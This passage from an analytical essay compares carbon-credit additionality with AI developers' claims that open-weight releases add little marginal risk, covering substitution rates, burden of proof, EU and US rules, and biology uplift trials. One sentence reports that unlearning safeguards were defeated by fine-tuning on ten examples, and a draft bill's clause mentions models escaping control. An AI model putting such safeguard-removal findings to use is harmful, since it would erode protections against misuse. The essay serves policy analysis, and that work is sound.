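The estimate of added harm is proportionally most sensitive to the substitution rate when that rate is high, which is also when developers are most likely to rely on it. If the rate falls from 95% to 90%, added harm doubles from 5 units to 10, whereas a fall from 60% to 55% raises it only from 40 to 45. A developer who claims 95% therefore needs very precise evidence.

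High substitution rates are also harder to reach than they seem, because they require several conditions to hold at once. Suppose that without the new model, 90% of attackers would know of an alternative, 80% of those would manage to switch, and the alternative would let them do 90% as much damage. Although each figure is high, the substitution rate is only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, so the release adds about 35 units. To reach a rate of 95%, the three figures would need to average more than 98%.

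Some attackers might already use another model and gain nothing from the new one. The calculation should leave out any harm they would have done with the old model anyway. This is another reason to ask how people came to use a model and what they used before, although attackers are unlikely to answer a survey.

### The first six months

The phrase "others will release it anyway" leaves out when. Suppose attackers do 10 units of harm a month with a new open model, and no substitute exists for the first six months. A rival then publishes an equivalent, and the substitution rate rises from zero to 95%. The first model now adds only half a unit of harm a month, but it has already added 60 units.

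The choice of period can hide this:

| Time since release | Harm done with the model | Harm added by the release | Average substitution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 2 years | 240 | 69 | 71% |
| 5 years | 600 | 87 | 86% |

The developer can report a higher substitution rate by counting more years, even though the total harm added by its release keeps growing. A more informative report would give the number of months the model had no equivalent and how much harm attackers could do in that time.

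Six months can be especially valuable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a period in which AI may give defenders a temporary advantage. If defenders use those months to fix flaws, even an identical model released later by a rival does less harm than the first release would have done. The rival's release is therefore a poor guide to what withholding the first model would achieve.

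The date of a rival's release can also be misleading, because that release may partly depend on the one it is used to excuse. If the first developer publishes in January and the rival follows in April, the rival may have learned from the published model or rushed to keep up with it. If it would otherwise have waited until September, the January release had an effect for eight months, not three. Preston made a related point about coal when he suggested that other countries might follow Australia's lead in refusing a mine, so the substitute supply could also partly depend on Australia's decision.

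The delay is sometimes short. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models similar to gpt-oss within weeks, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that withholding gpt-oss would have delayed access to such a model only briefly. OpenAI couldn't have been certain of this when it decided, but a forecast based on models that rivals have nearly finished is much more reliable than one based on the assumption that somebody will eventually catch up.

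### Harm that no single developer causes

Sometimes the substitution argument is correct for each developer and still gives an absurd result for all of them together. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, none of which provided protection. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway, because the other four mines provided more than enough exposure.

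A simple test of causation asks whether the harm would have happened without a particular owner's conduct. Under that test, none of the five owners caused the disease, even though together they plainly did. Courts in some jurisdictions hold each owner liable in such cases. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims, but they don't give a full legal analysis. Such claims are most likely when there is an identifiable victim, such as someone whose face appears in sexual images made with several different models.

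Preston's judgment quotes a Dutch climate case that raised a similar problem. The Dutch government had argued that its emissions were too small to matter. The appeal court in The Hague replied that if this were a good defence, every country could use it and nobody would have to act.

For AI, the same gap between one developer holding back and all of them holding back can be very large. Suppose publishing open-weight models that can help amateurs make biological weapons raises the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by 1 in 300. That is an average of 100,000 extra deaths a year, although most years would have none. Suppose also that five developers have published equivalent models, and that if any one of them had held back, the average would have been only 2% lower. Each developer can say that its release accounts for 2,000 deaths a year. Those figures add up to 10,000,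 which leaves 90,000 deaths a year that no developer has counted.

The 90,000 deaths are left uncounted because each developer assumes that all four others publish, including those that published later. A rolling baseline, which includes only earlier releases, would assign most of the deaths to whoever published first.

Both figures are correct, but they apply to different decisions. If one developer is deciding alone and can't influence the rest, 2,000 is the relevant number. If a government can set a rule for all five, it should consider the 100,000, along with what researchers, businesses and defenders would lose if none of the models were available. A regulator who added up the developers' own estimates would think the rule could save at most 10,000 lives a year.

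### What one company's restraint can achieve

None of this refutes a developer who can show that equivalents already exist. If three open models are just as capable, as easy to run and as well known, withholding a fourth will stop very few attackers and will deprive some researchers and small companies of a useful tool. Safeguards can also achieve little in this situation. A company could spend months building a filter that attackers avoid by using a rival's unfiltered model, when the same engineers could have been fixing vulnerable software or helping laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA.

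Restraint can even make things worse. If the most careful developer withdraws, its customers may move to one that does less testing. A company that falls behind may also lose money and influence that it would have used to improve safety. These are serious arguments, and Preston's "logical flaw" isn't enough to rebut them. A planning court can refuse an unacceptable mine and leave the next application to the next judge, but a developer that wants to reduce total harm has to consider what happens after it withholds a model.

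The argument is strongest for models that are already public, but developers often extend it to models that they merely expect. It also applies to only one type of risk at a time. A rival's model that is just as good at hacking doesn't justify weaker safeguards in biology, and OpenAI's clause accordingly limits any change to the capability concerned.

Williams and colleagues also worry that if every company reasons this way, the least responsible developer could set the standard for the whole industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the strength of safeguards is rated from 0 to 100, four companies are at 80, and a fifth drops to 30. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the four could all drop to 31 and still be more protective than the fifth. Each would also have to judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully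 increased, but it could point to the fifth company, and later to the others that had lowered their safeguards.

A company that really believes its own restraint is useless has good reason to support rules that also bind its rivals. Anthropic's old clause made this link explicit by promising that if the company lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it would acknowledge the overall risk and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to act. Developers could go further and state in advance which safeguards they would adopt, or which models they would keep private, if the others agreed to do the same. A developer would give up little by making this offer if its rivals refused, and if enough of them accepted, there would no longer be the substitutes that the argument depends on.

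## Who has to prove what would have happened

The US coal regulator lost in court because it had no evidence that other mines would replace the Wyoming coal. If the environmental groups had been required to show that other mines wouldn't, the regulator might have won. The difference is the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question. A separate rule, the standard of proof, determines how convincing the evidence has to be. Both rules matter a lot for carbon credits and AI releases, because evidence rarely settles what would have happened otherwise.

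### A burden that was easy to meet

The rules of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) put the burden of proof on the developer, who had to justify the baseline and show that the project needed the credits. A developer who couldn't was supposed to get none. In practice, the CDM usually approved projects, including most of the Indian wind farms that applied and nearly all the Chinese ones.

One reason was the procedure. The developer only had to persuade an auditor whom it was paying. After that, registration went ahead unless somebody objected in time, and anyone with doubts knew much less about the project than the developer did.

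Offset schemes have also accepted weak proof. The law professors James Salzman and David Weisbach, in *The Additionality Double Standard* (2024), describe how the Massachusetts Audubon Society, a conservation group, sold offsets on 9,700 acres of land that it was almost certainly going to conserve anyway. California's regulator certified the offsets because the society could legally have logged the land, which is much easier to show than that it would have done so.

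Unlike a lawsuit, an offset sale has no opponent with something to lose who will test the evidence. Salzman and Weisbach point out that a seller can charge less for something it was going to do anyway, and a buyer may be happy with the lower price.

### Conservative numbers and presumed additionality

One remedy is to credit only the low end of an uncertain estimate. If the evidence shows that a project avoided between 10,000 and 40,000 tonnes of emissions, a conservative regulator issues 10,000 credits. The developer bears the cost of the uncertainty and has a reason to reduce it, since better measurements that raised the low end to 25,000 tonnes would earn another 15,000 credits.

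But a discount hurts good projects most. Suppose credits sell for $10 and the regulator issues one credit for every two tonnes claimed, so a developer earns $5 per tonne. A project that costs $8 per tonne no longer goes ahead. A project that would have happened anyway has no extra costs to cover, so its owner still applies. The regulator issues fewer credits in total, but a larger share of them may be worthless.

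Another remedy is to presume that whole types of project are additional. According to Salzman and Weisbach, Verra allows this if a project goes beyond what the law requires and its type meets one of three conditions:

- adoption is at most 5% of its potential, and if the technology has been on sale locally for less than three years, significant barriers also stand in its way;
- it isn't the most economically attractive option;
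- it has no significant revenue apart from carbon credits.

With a list, the regulator answers the question once, and no developer has to speculate about its own motives. But any mistake then applies to the whole category. For example, a technology at 4% of its potential may be spreading quickly without help. The regulator still has to decide how many credits each project deserves, which is where the crediting of HFC-23 went wrong.

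### The Paris Agreement's downward adjustment

The CDM's successor, the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, requires cautious baselines. Under rules governments agreed in Glasgow in 2021, a baseline must be below business as usual, meaning the emissions expected without the project. A developer may base it on the best available technology, the best-performing comparable activities, or actual or historical emissions adjusted downward. The developer must still show that the project would not have happened without the mechanism.

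Suppose the regulator cuts every baseline by 10%. In the forest example, the developer claimed a baseline of 100,000 tonnes and actual emissions were 60,000, so the project earned 40,000 credits. After the cut, the baseline is 90,000 and the project earns 30,000 credits. If the cut grows by one percentage point a year, it reaches 20% in the eleventh year, and the project earns 20,000 credits that year.

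The true baseline in that example was 70,000 tonnes, so the project avoided only 10,000 and still gets too many credits after the cut. A percentage cut fully corrects only errors that are no larger than the cut. A developer who expects the cut can also cancel it by claiming a baseline of 111,000 tonnes. The cut works best together with data that the developer doesn't choose, such as the regional deforestation figures that Verra now supplies.

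The mechanism's supervisory body adopted a detailed standard for baselines in May 2025 and its first new crediting method, for landfill gas, that October. Projects moving over from the CDM could keep their old methods for a limited time. It is too early to tell whether the new rules will prevent over-crediting.

### Do offsets face a double standard?

Salzman and Weisbach object that governments rarely demand this kind of proof from anyone else they pay. The Low-Income Housing Tax Credit, an American subsidy for affordable housing, has helped finance about 3 million homes since 1986. Developers would surely have built some of them without the credit, but nobody has to show which ones. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 set aside $369 billion for climate and energy, and none of its six most expensive provisions tests for additionality.

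Salzman and Weisbach think the difference between offsets and subsidies is mostly one of framing. People call a subsidy "poorly targeted" if it pays for something that would have happened anyway, but they call an offset fake for the same reason. Salzman and Weisbach consider project-by-project testing "plausibly both costly and ineffective", and would borrow cheaper methods from other subsidies.

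Salzman and Weisbach are probably right about the testing, given how many weak projects passed it. But mistakes with offsets can increase emissions. If a project sells ten one-tonne credits and six are non-additional, it avoids four tonnes while the buyers emit ten, so emissions rise by six. By contrast, if a government subsidises ten homes and developers would have built six of them anyway, it gets poor value but still adds four homes. Salzman and Weisbach acknowledge that non-additional offsets undermine a cap on emissions, but they give this less weight than it deserves. A company that paid for the same project without using it to justify its own emissions would not need such strict proof.

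AI developers could make a similar complaint, since publishers of chemistry textbooks and ordinary software don't have to prove that they add little risk. Here too, whether developers should have to prove it depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. A mistake about most models would do little damage, but a mistake about the most capable ones could kill many people.

### Harm of 5 to 40, benefit of 15

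Suppose everyone agrees that publishing a model's weights would bring 15 units of benefit, but estimates of the added harm run from 5 to 40. A range this wide is realistic. If attackers would do 100 units of harm with the model, estimates of the substitution rate only have to run from 60% to 95% to produce it. The release could therefore do anything from 10 units of net good to 25 units of net harm.

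If the government has to prove net harm, it can't, because the added harm might be only 5, so the release proceeds. If the developer has to prove net benefit, it can't, because the added harm might be 40, so the weights stay private.

The standard of proof can change this. If every value from 5 to 40 is equally likely, the chance that the harm exceeds 15 is 25 ÷ 35, or about 71%.

| Standard of proof | Government must prove net harm | Developer must prove net benefit |
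|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Release blocked | Release blocked |
| 90% certain | Release proceeds | Release blocked |

At the lower standard, the burden makes no difference, because a 71% chance of net harm is enough for the government to meet that standard. At 90%, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden loses. A rule that gives the government the burden and demands near certainty will therefore allow many releases that are probably harmful.

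### From monitoring to a court order in the United States

In 2024, the US government left the burden of proof on those who wanted to restrict open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had to advise the White House on them. Its report, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concluded that quantifying marginal risks and benefits was "extremely difficult" even for someone who could predict exactly how capable models would become. It recommended that the government monitor the technology and collect better evidence before deciding on any restrictions.

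NTIA suggested watching the best closed models as an early warning, since open models would probably match them within months or years. This would have worked in 2026, when GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by about four months. But monitoring only helps if somebody can act on the findings before the weights are public.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025, and the administration's AI Action Plan that July aimed to encourage open-weight models. The government has since become more willing to intervene against particular AI products. The Cato Institute (2026) describes a June 2026 directive that stopped Anthropic from offering certain models to foreign nationals, possibly including its own employees. The directive restricted closed models and didn't set a general rule for publishing weights.

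Congress is considering several bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded Trahan to support an earlier draft. In September, Semafor reported that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were preparing another bill. Democrats take control of both houses in January. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have disagreed about open source all year.

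### Anthropic's draft bill

In its own framework, published in June 2026, Anthropic said developers should test their models for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, and answer to an agency with the power to act (Anthropic, 2026). The accompanying page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said the government should be able to block or deter models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

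The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress set a stricter test for blocking a model. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

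The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. If the department won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

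The requirement that a risk be imminent is a particular problem for open weights. Suppose tests show that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and experts expect somebody to try within three years. The risk is foreseeable, but a court may well find that it isn't imminent. By the time somebody is about to attack, the weights may have been public for years, and an order against the developer won't affect the copies. The same order would be much more useful for a closed model, which the developer can switch off.

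The government would also depend on evidence from evaluators whom the developers could pay. The evaluators would assess models every 180 days and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But Hashim notes that they could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

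There is a reasonable case for involving a court. The June directive gave AI companies good reason to worry about arbitrary orders, and a judge who examines the evidence is a useful safeguard. But a bill could keep the court's role and still lower the standard of proof, or let the government briefly delay a release on weaker evidence.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that this still made the draft a poor starting point for negotiation. Anthropic called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it.

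### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei went further a few weeks later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation based on five principles:

- risk assessment requirements;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators embedded in AI companies;
- speed limits on AI systems that help build their successors;
- control over the pace of frontier development.

The embedded evaluators would make it more realistic to put the burden of proof on the government. They would have access similar to an employee's, so they could learn things that an outsider who tests a finished model can't. Anthropic has already begun working with some embedded evaluators.

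Under the speed limit Amodei suggests, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply by default, without anyone having to prove that a particular model was dangerous. Amodei means this for AI development inside companies, but a legislature could use the same idea for open-weight releases by requiring a fixed period between notifying the regulator and publishing the weights.

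Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also claims that Anthropic, by working responsibly, could reduce overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist", and he believes the company's record supports its strategy. But nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic, so this claim deserves the same scrutiny as a claim that releasing a set of weights adds little risk.

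### Europe's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union puts more of the burden on developers. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, sets out one way to comply. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Code does not bind companies or courts, but the Code and the European Commission's guidelines together are the most authoritative interpretation of the Act available until a court rules.

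A company that signs the Code may release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as weak tests or safeguards that users can remove. It must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess.

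But the company chooses its own criteria and decides whether it has met them. It has to send the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model, but doesn't have to wait for approval. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late, as long as the company sends an interim version. The Code also tells companies to withdraw or recall a model if necessary, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

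A model has fewer requirements if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or it has since gone through the full risk assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its report.
- The company knows enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for others if the company has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
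- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must not create a materially different way for harm to occur. On relevant tests of general and dangerous capabilities, it must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, though the company may disregard small increases that add no material risk. It must also have no other known differences that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies for a given risk, the company doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk after release, but it must justify the comparison to the AI Office.

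This is a presumption much like Verra's lists, and it protects against a rising baseline better than DeepSeek's L1 tier does. Suppose the reference model scores 100 and a new model scores 102, which the company treats as a minor increase. The new model has gone through only a reduced assessment, so it arguably can't serve as the reference for a third model that scores 104, and the company would have to compare the third model with the original reference model. If the reference model itself turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

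The first condition is looser, because a model from before July 2025 can qualify even if no one has found its risks acceptable. The cutoff date at least keeps this exception from growing. An open-weight model can also serve as a reference, but downloading its weights may not be enough, because a full assessment would need information that the weights don't reveal.

The Code's security rules use a looser comparison. Companies must protect a model from theft unless it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The open-weight model doesn't have to be safe. The comparison also has no cut-off date, so more closed models may become exempt whenever a developer publishes stronger weights. But the Code requires the comparison to be with a single version of a model, so a company can't combine one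 rival's strength in biology with another's in hacking.

| Rule or proposal | Who has to show what | If the evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA's 2024 advice | Government gathers evidence before restricting anything | The release proceeds |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department must show an imminent catastrophic risk | The release proceeds |
| EU *Code of Practice* | The developer must show that risks are acceptable under its own criteria | The developer should hold back, but it judges the evidence itself |
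| DeepSeek's L3 tier | DeepSeek must find a safety margin below its red line | DeepSeek keeps the weights private |

### The case for putting the burden on developers

The developer knows more about its model than anyone else and controls most of the evidence before release, because it decides which tests to run, how rigorously to run them and how much to publish. If the government has to prove danger, thorough testing may give it the evidence it needs to block the release, so the developer has a reason to test less. Putting the burden of proof on the developer reverses this incentive, because missing tests then count against it.

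This argument is weaker for the baseline. A developer knows little about its rivals' plans or about which tools attackers would otherwise use, and an intelligence agency may know more.

Open-weight releases can't be undone, which is another reason for caution. Suppose a release has an 80% chance of adding 5 units of harm and a 20% chance of adding 40. The expected harm is 12, so publishing a model with a benefit of 15 gains 3 units on average. If the developer could instead wait six months, lose 2 units of benefit, and learn which level of harm to expect, it would publish only if the harm was 5. It would then have an 80% chance of gaining 8 units, for an average gain of 6.4. Waiting is better even though publishing at once would probably do more good than harm.

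The calculation assumes that the six months will settle the question. If nobody learns anything, the wait wastes 2 units of benefit. A developer or regulator who wants a delay should be able to say what they expect to learn from it.

### The case for putting it on government

Blocking a release also harms people who are hard to identify, such as a researcher who would have used the model to find a drug or a small business that can't afford a closed model. Regulators get blamed for disasters they allow, but few people notice the benefits they prevent, so regulators will probably block too much if developers always have to prove net benefit.

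Proof also costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily. Salzman and Weisbach cite a study of tropical forest projects from about ten years earlier, in which insurance, monitoring and certification together cost between 30% and 270% of a project's income. Regulatory approval accounted for 8% to 50% of those costs. At the top of both ranges, approval alone could cost more than the project earned. An AI rule that required $5 million of testing would be a minor expense for OpenAI but might stop a university from publishing at all. Established companies would face less competition, whether or not the rule made anyone safer.

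Developers also object that they can't prove a negative. They are right that no test can show that nobody will ever use a model to make a weapon, which is a good reason not to require such proof. But a regulator can ask for something narrower and testable, such as evidence that the model, after competent fine-tuning, gives novices no more help with a specified task than a named open model does.

### Burdens that rise with capability

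The weight of these arguments depends on how capable the model is compared with those already public. If it is weaker than several public models, the benefits lost by blocking it and the cost of producing proof matter more than the small risk, so the government should have to justify blocking it. If it is far ahead of every open model, the developer's private knowledge and the impossibility of a recall matter more, so the developer should have to show that publishing it is acceptable. For models in between, a regulator could require a standard set of tests and block the release if net harm is more likely than not.

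The hard part is deciding where a model belongs. Anthropic's June framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). The financial threshold exempts small companies, but their models can be just as useful to an attacker. Computing thresholds also go out of date. NTIA had this problem in 2024, when its instructions covered models with at least 10 billion parameters, although many highly capable open models were smaller. A better rule would use size to decide who must run a few cheap tests, and the results to decide who has the burden of proof.

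A regulator could also divide the burden of proof between the developer and the government. The developer would have to show what a capable attacker can do with its model, because it can test this better than anyone. The government would have to justify the estimate of what attackers could do without the model, since it knows most about that.

Finally, a regulator could set a cautious default that the developer can replace with evidence, as conservative crediting does for carbon projects. In the example, the regulator would assume 40 units of added harm, so the weights would stay private. If the developer showed that attackers could do at most 30 units of harm with its model, instead of 100, the same substitution rates would put the added harm between 1.5 and 12. That is below the benefit of 15, so the developer could publish the weights. A developer whose model is low-risk would have a strong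 reason to run the tests, and the government wouldn't have to prove that a disaster was imminent.

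## Where carbon credits and model releases differ

Rules written for carbon projects will suit AI releases only if the two kinds of claim go wrong for similar reasons and do similar harm when they do. But some differences between them make a mistaken low-risk claim worse than a worthless credit, and others make the record of carbon offsets a poor guide to AI.

### What a mistake permits

A carbon credit lets its buyer emit a tonne somewhere else. Cabiyo and Field (2025) point out in *Embracing imperfection* that if the credit turns out to be worthless, usually nobody has to make up the missing tonne, so the climate bears the loss. But that loss is limited, because a one-tonne credit can't justify more than one tonne of emissions. The project behind the credit may also be useful anyway. For example, a wind farm that didn't need credits still produces clean electricity.

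A finding that a model adds little risk supports releasing that model, and the size of the claimed risk does not limit the harm the model could do. A developer who reports an added risk of 1 point may have added 6 points, or 60. This is a reason to check low-risk claims more carefully than carbon credits.

A credit seller gains from every extra tonne of emissions in the baseline, while an AI developer gains from a lower risk estimate only if it affects whether the release goes ahead or how people react to it. Most developers can publish without anyone's approval. They may therefore skew their estimates less often than credit sellers do. Their incentive to do so is strongest when a model is close to a risk limit, which is also when a mistake is most dangerous.

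### Tonnes and disasters

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever someone emits it, so if one project falls 1,000 tonnes short of its claim and another exceeds its claim by 1,000, the atmosphere is no worse off. Tonnes aren't perfectly interchangeable, though. Romm and colleagues cite researchers who argue that carbon stored in forests shouldn't offset fossil fuel emissions, because much of the fossil carbon stays in the air for centuries and a forest can burn down much sooner.

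Harms from misuse don't cancel out like this. A drop in phishing emails doesn't make up for a pandemic, and most of the expected harm may come from a few very rare disasters. Suppose each release of a certain kind has a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a disaster that kills 100,000 people. That is an average of 500 deaths per release. Yet there is about a 90% chance that 20 such releases would cause no disaster, and every developer's claim of low risk would then appear correct.

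Offset researchers can find evidence of over-crediting every year by checking how many trees are still standing on similar land nearby. The harm from an open-weight release may come from a rare event, so a good record supports an AI developer's claims less than it would a credit seller's, and the case for scrutiny before release is stronger.

### Reserves, and weights that nobody can recall

Forest carbon can return to the air, which registries call a reversal. They insure against reversals with a shared reserve of credits called a buffer pool. Cabiyo and Field report that Verra's pool holds credits for more than 70 million tonnes, and that projects contribute roughly 10% to 20% of their credits. If a wildfire releases the carbon behind 50,000 credits, the registry cancels 50,000 credits from the pool, and the buyers' credits stay valid.

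The pool works best if it covers many kinds of project and risk. Climate change makes it harder to spread the risk, because drought, fire and pests can damage many forests at once. Someone also has to notice the loss. Romm and colleagues cite a review of 174 tree-planting organisations that had planted more than a billion trees. Only 18% mentioned any monitoring after planting.

AI has nothing like this reserve. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A government could make developers pay into a compensation fund, but the money wouldn't undo an attack the way a cancelled credit can make up for a lost tonne. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that if a developer learns after publication that its model is too dangerous, any response has to come from the wider community of users, hosting sites and defenders.

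The closest substitute for a reserve is a wider safety margin before release. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because fewer safeguards will survive publication. They consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable measures, because users can't reactivate a capability that the model never learned, though they can still supply the missing information. Attempts to remove knowledge from a trained model have been much less durable. Researchers have defeated leading methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

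The strongest reason to be stricter with model weights than with carbon credits is that a release can't be undone. Carbon markets have some ways to correct a mistake after issuing a credit, and their record is still poor.

### Benefits need a baseline too

The formula for credits counts only greenhouse gases. Many projects also advertise other benefits, such as jobs or wildlife protection, and Romm and colleagues report that credits from these projects sell at a premium. But developers have often overstated these benefits, and some forest projects have involved evictions.

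For a model release, the benefits are a central part of the decision. Tse and colleagues list many, including:

- outside researchers can audit the model and study its inner workings;
- defenders can adapt it and run it on their own computers;
- hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can keep that data on site;
- developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect.

The lesson from offsets applies less strongly to model releases, because a model that adds some risk may still be worth publishing, while a worthless credit used to justify extra emissions does little good.

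The size of the benefits is uncertain, however. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models. They infer a likely benefit from related research, such as an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% of GDP in the long run.

Some of a release's benefits, like some of its harms, would have happened anyway. Suppose people would do 100 units of harm and 150 units of good with a new model. If 90% of both would have happened anyway with existing models, the release adds 10 units of harm and 15 of good. A developer who makes this adjustment only for harm compares 10 with 150. But researchers may find it easier than attackers to switch to another model. If 95% of the good would have happened anyway, the release adds only 7.5 units of good and is harmful overall.

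### Thousands of projects and a few releases

Offset researchers have had thousands of projects to study. Romm and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that combined 65 studies covering 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued. At least 812 million of the credits studied probably didn't represent real reductions. The sample was also large enough to show that 722 million of those 812 million came from wind power, forest management and avoided deforestation.

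Developers publish only a few frontier open-weight models a year, and each differs from the last in its capabilities, its safeguards and the competing models available at the time. By the time there are enough releases to compare, the early ones will be obsolete. Nobody can yet estimate what share of claims that a release adds little risk are wrong, and it would be a mistake to assume it is about five in six, as it was for the credits in that analysis.

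### A trial with novices in a laboratory

One advantage AI researchers have is that they can randomly assign people to work with or without a model. Apart from chance, the two groups differ only in the help they get, so the group without the model shows what would have happened otherwise, at least for the task in the trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial of this kind in biology, which the researchers ran for the non-profit Active Site. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, and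 the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some individual steps. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

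The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

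How much AI access helps depends heavily on the kind of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. One explanation for the gap between the two trials is that laboratory work requires manual skill that people can't learn from text.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, found that this was only part of the explanation. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they went through the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. For one core task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right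 materials and method in their last attempt, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did.

The models in the trial often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might show a larger effect. A developer who cites the 2025 result to support a release today is relying on a test of much weaker models.

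### What a trial would need to show

These trials are slow compared with AI development. According to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that worked on the laboratory trial, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for more than a year. AI companies launched four new frontier models during that time. METR suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year and using quicker tests for each new model in between. But it notes that this works only if a company can reverse a release or tighten its safeguards when a trial finds a problem. A developer can't do either once it has released a model's weights, so the trial would have to come before the release.

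The trial also used a pre-AI baseline, since the comparison group had no AI tools. To test a developer's claim that an open-weight release adds little to existing open models, the trial would need a third group that uses the best open model already available. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers stop using the vague term "human uplift study" and name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual.

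A trial comparing a new model with the best existing open model would need many more people than one comparing it with the internet alone. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 18% with the best existing open model and 20% with the new one. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 20%, and about 6,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 18% and 20%. A trial of ordinary size would probably find no significant difference between the two models, and the developer could present this as evidence of low marginal risk even though the trial had little chance of detecting a difference that small.

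A trial of this kind can replace one guess in the calculation with a measurement, which offset developers could rarely do for their baselines. This is a reason to be more hopeful about checking AI claims than offset claims, provided the trials take place before release and use current models. The trials still cannot count attackers or show which model they would otherwise have used.

### Repairing offsets or giving up on them

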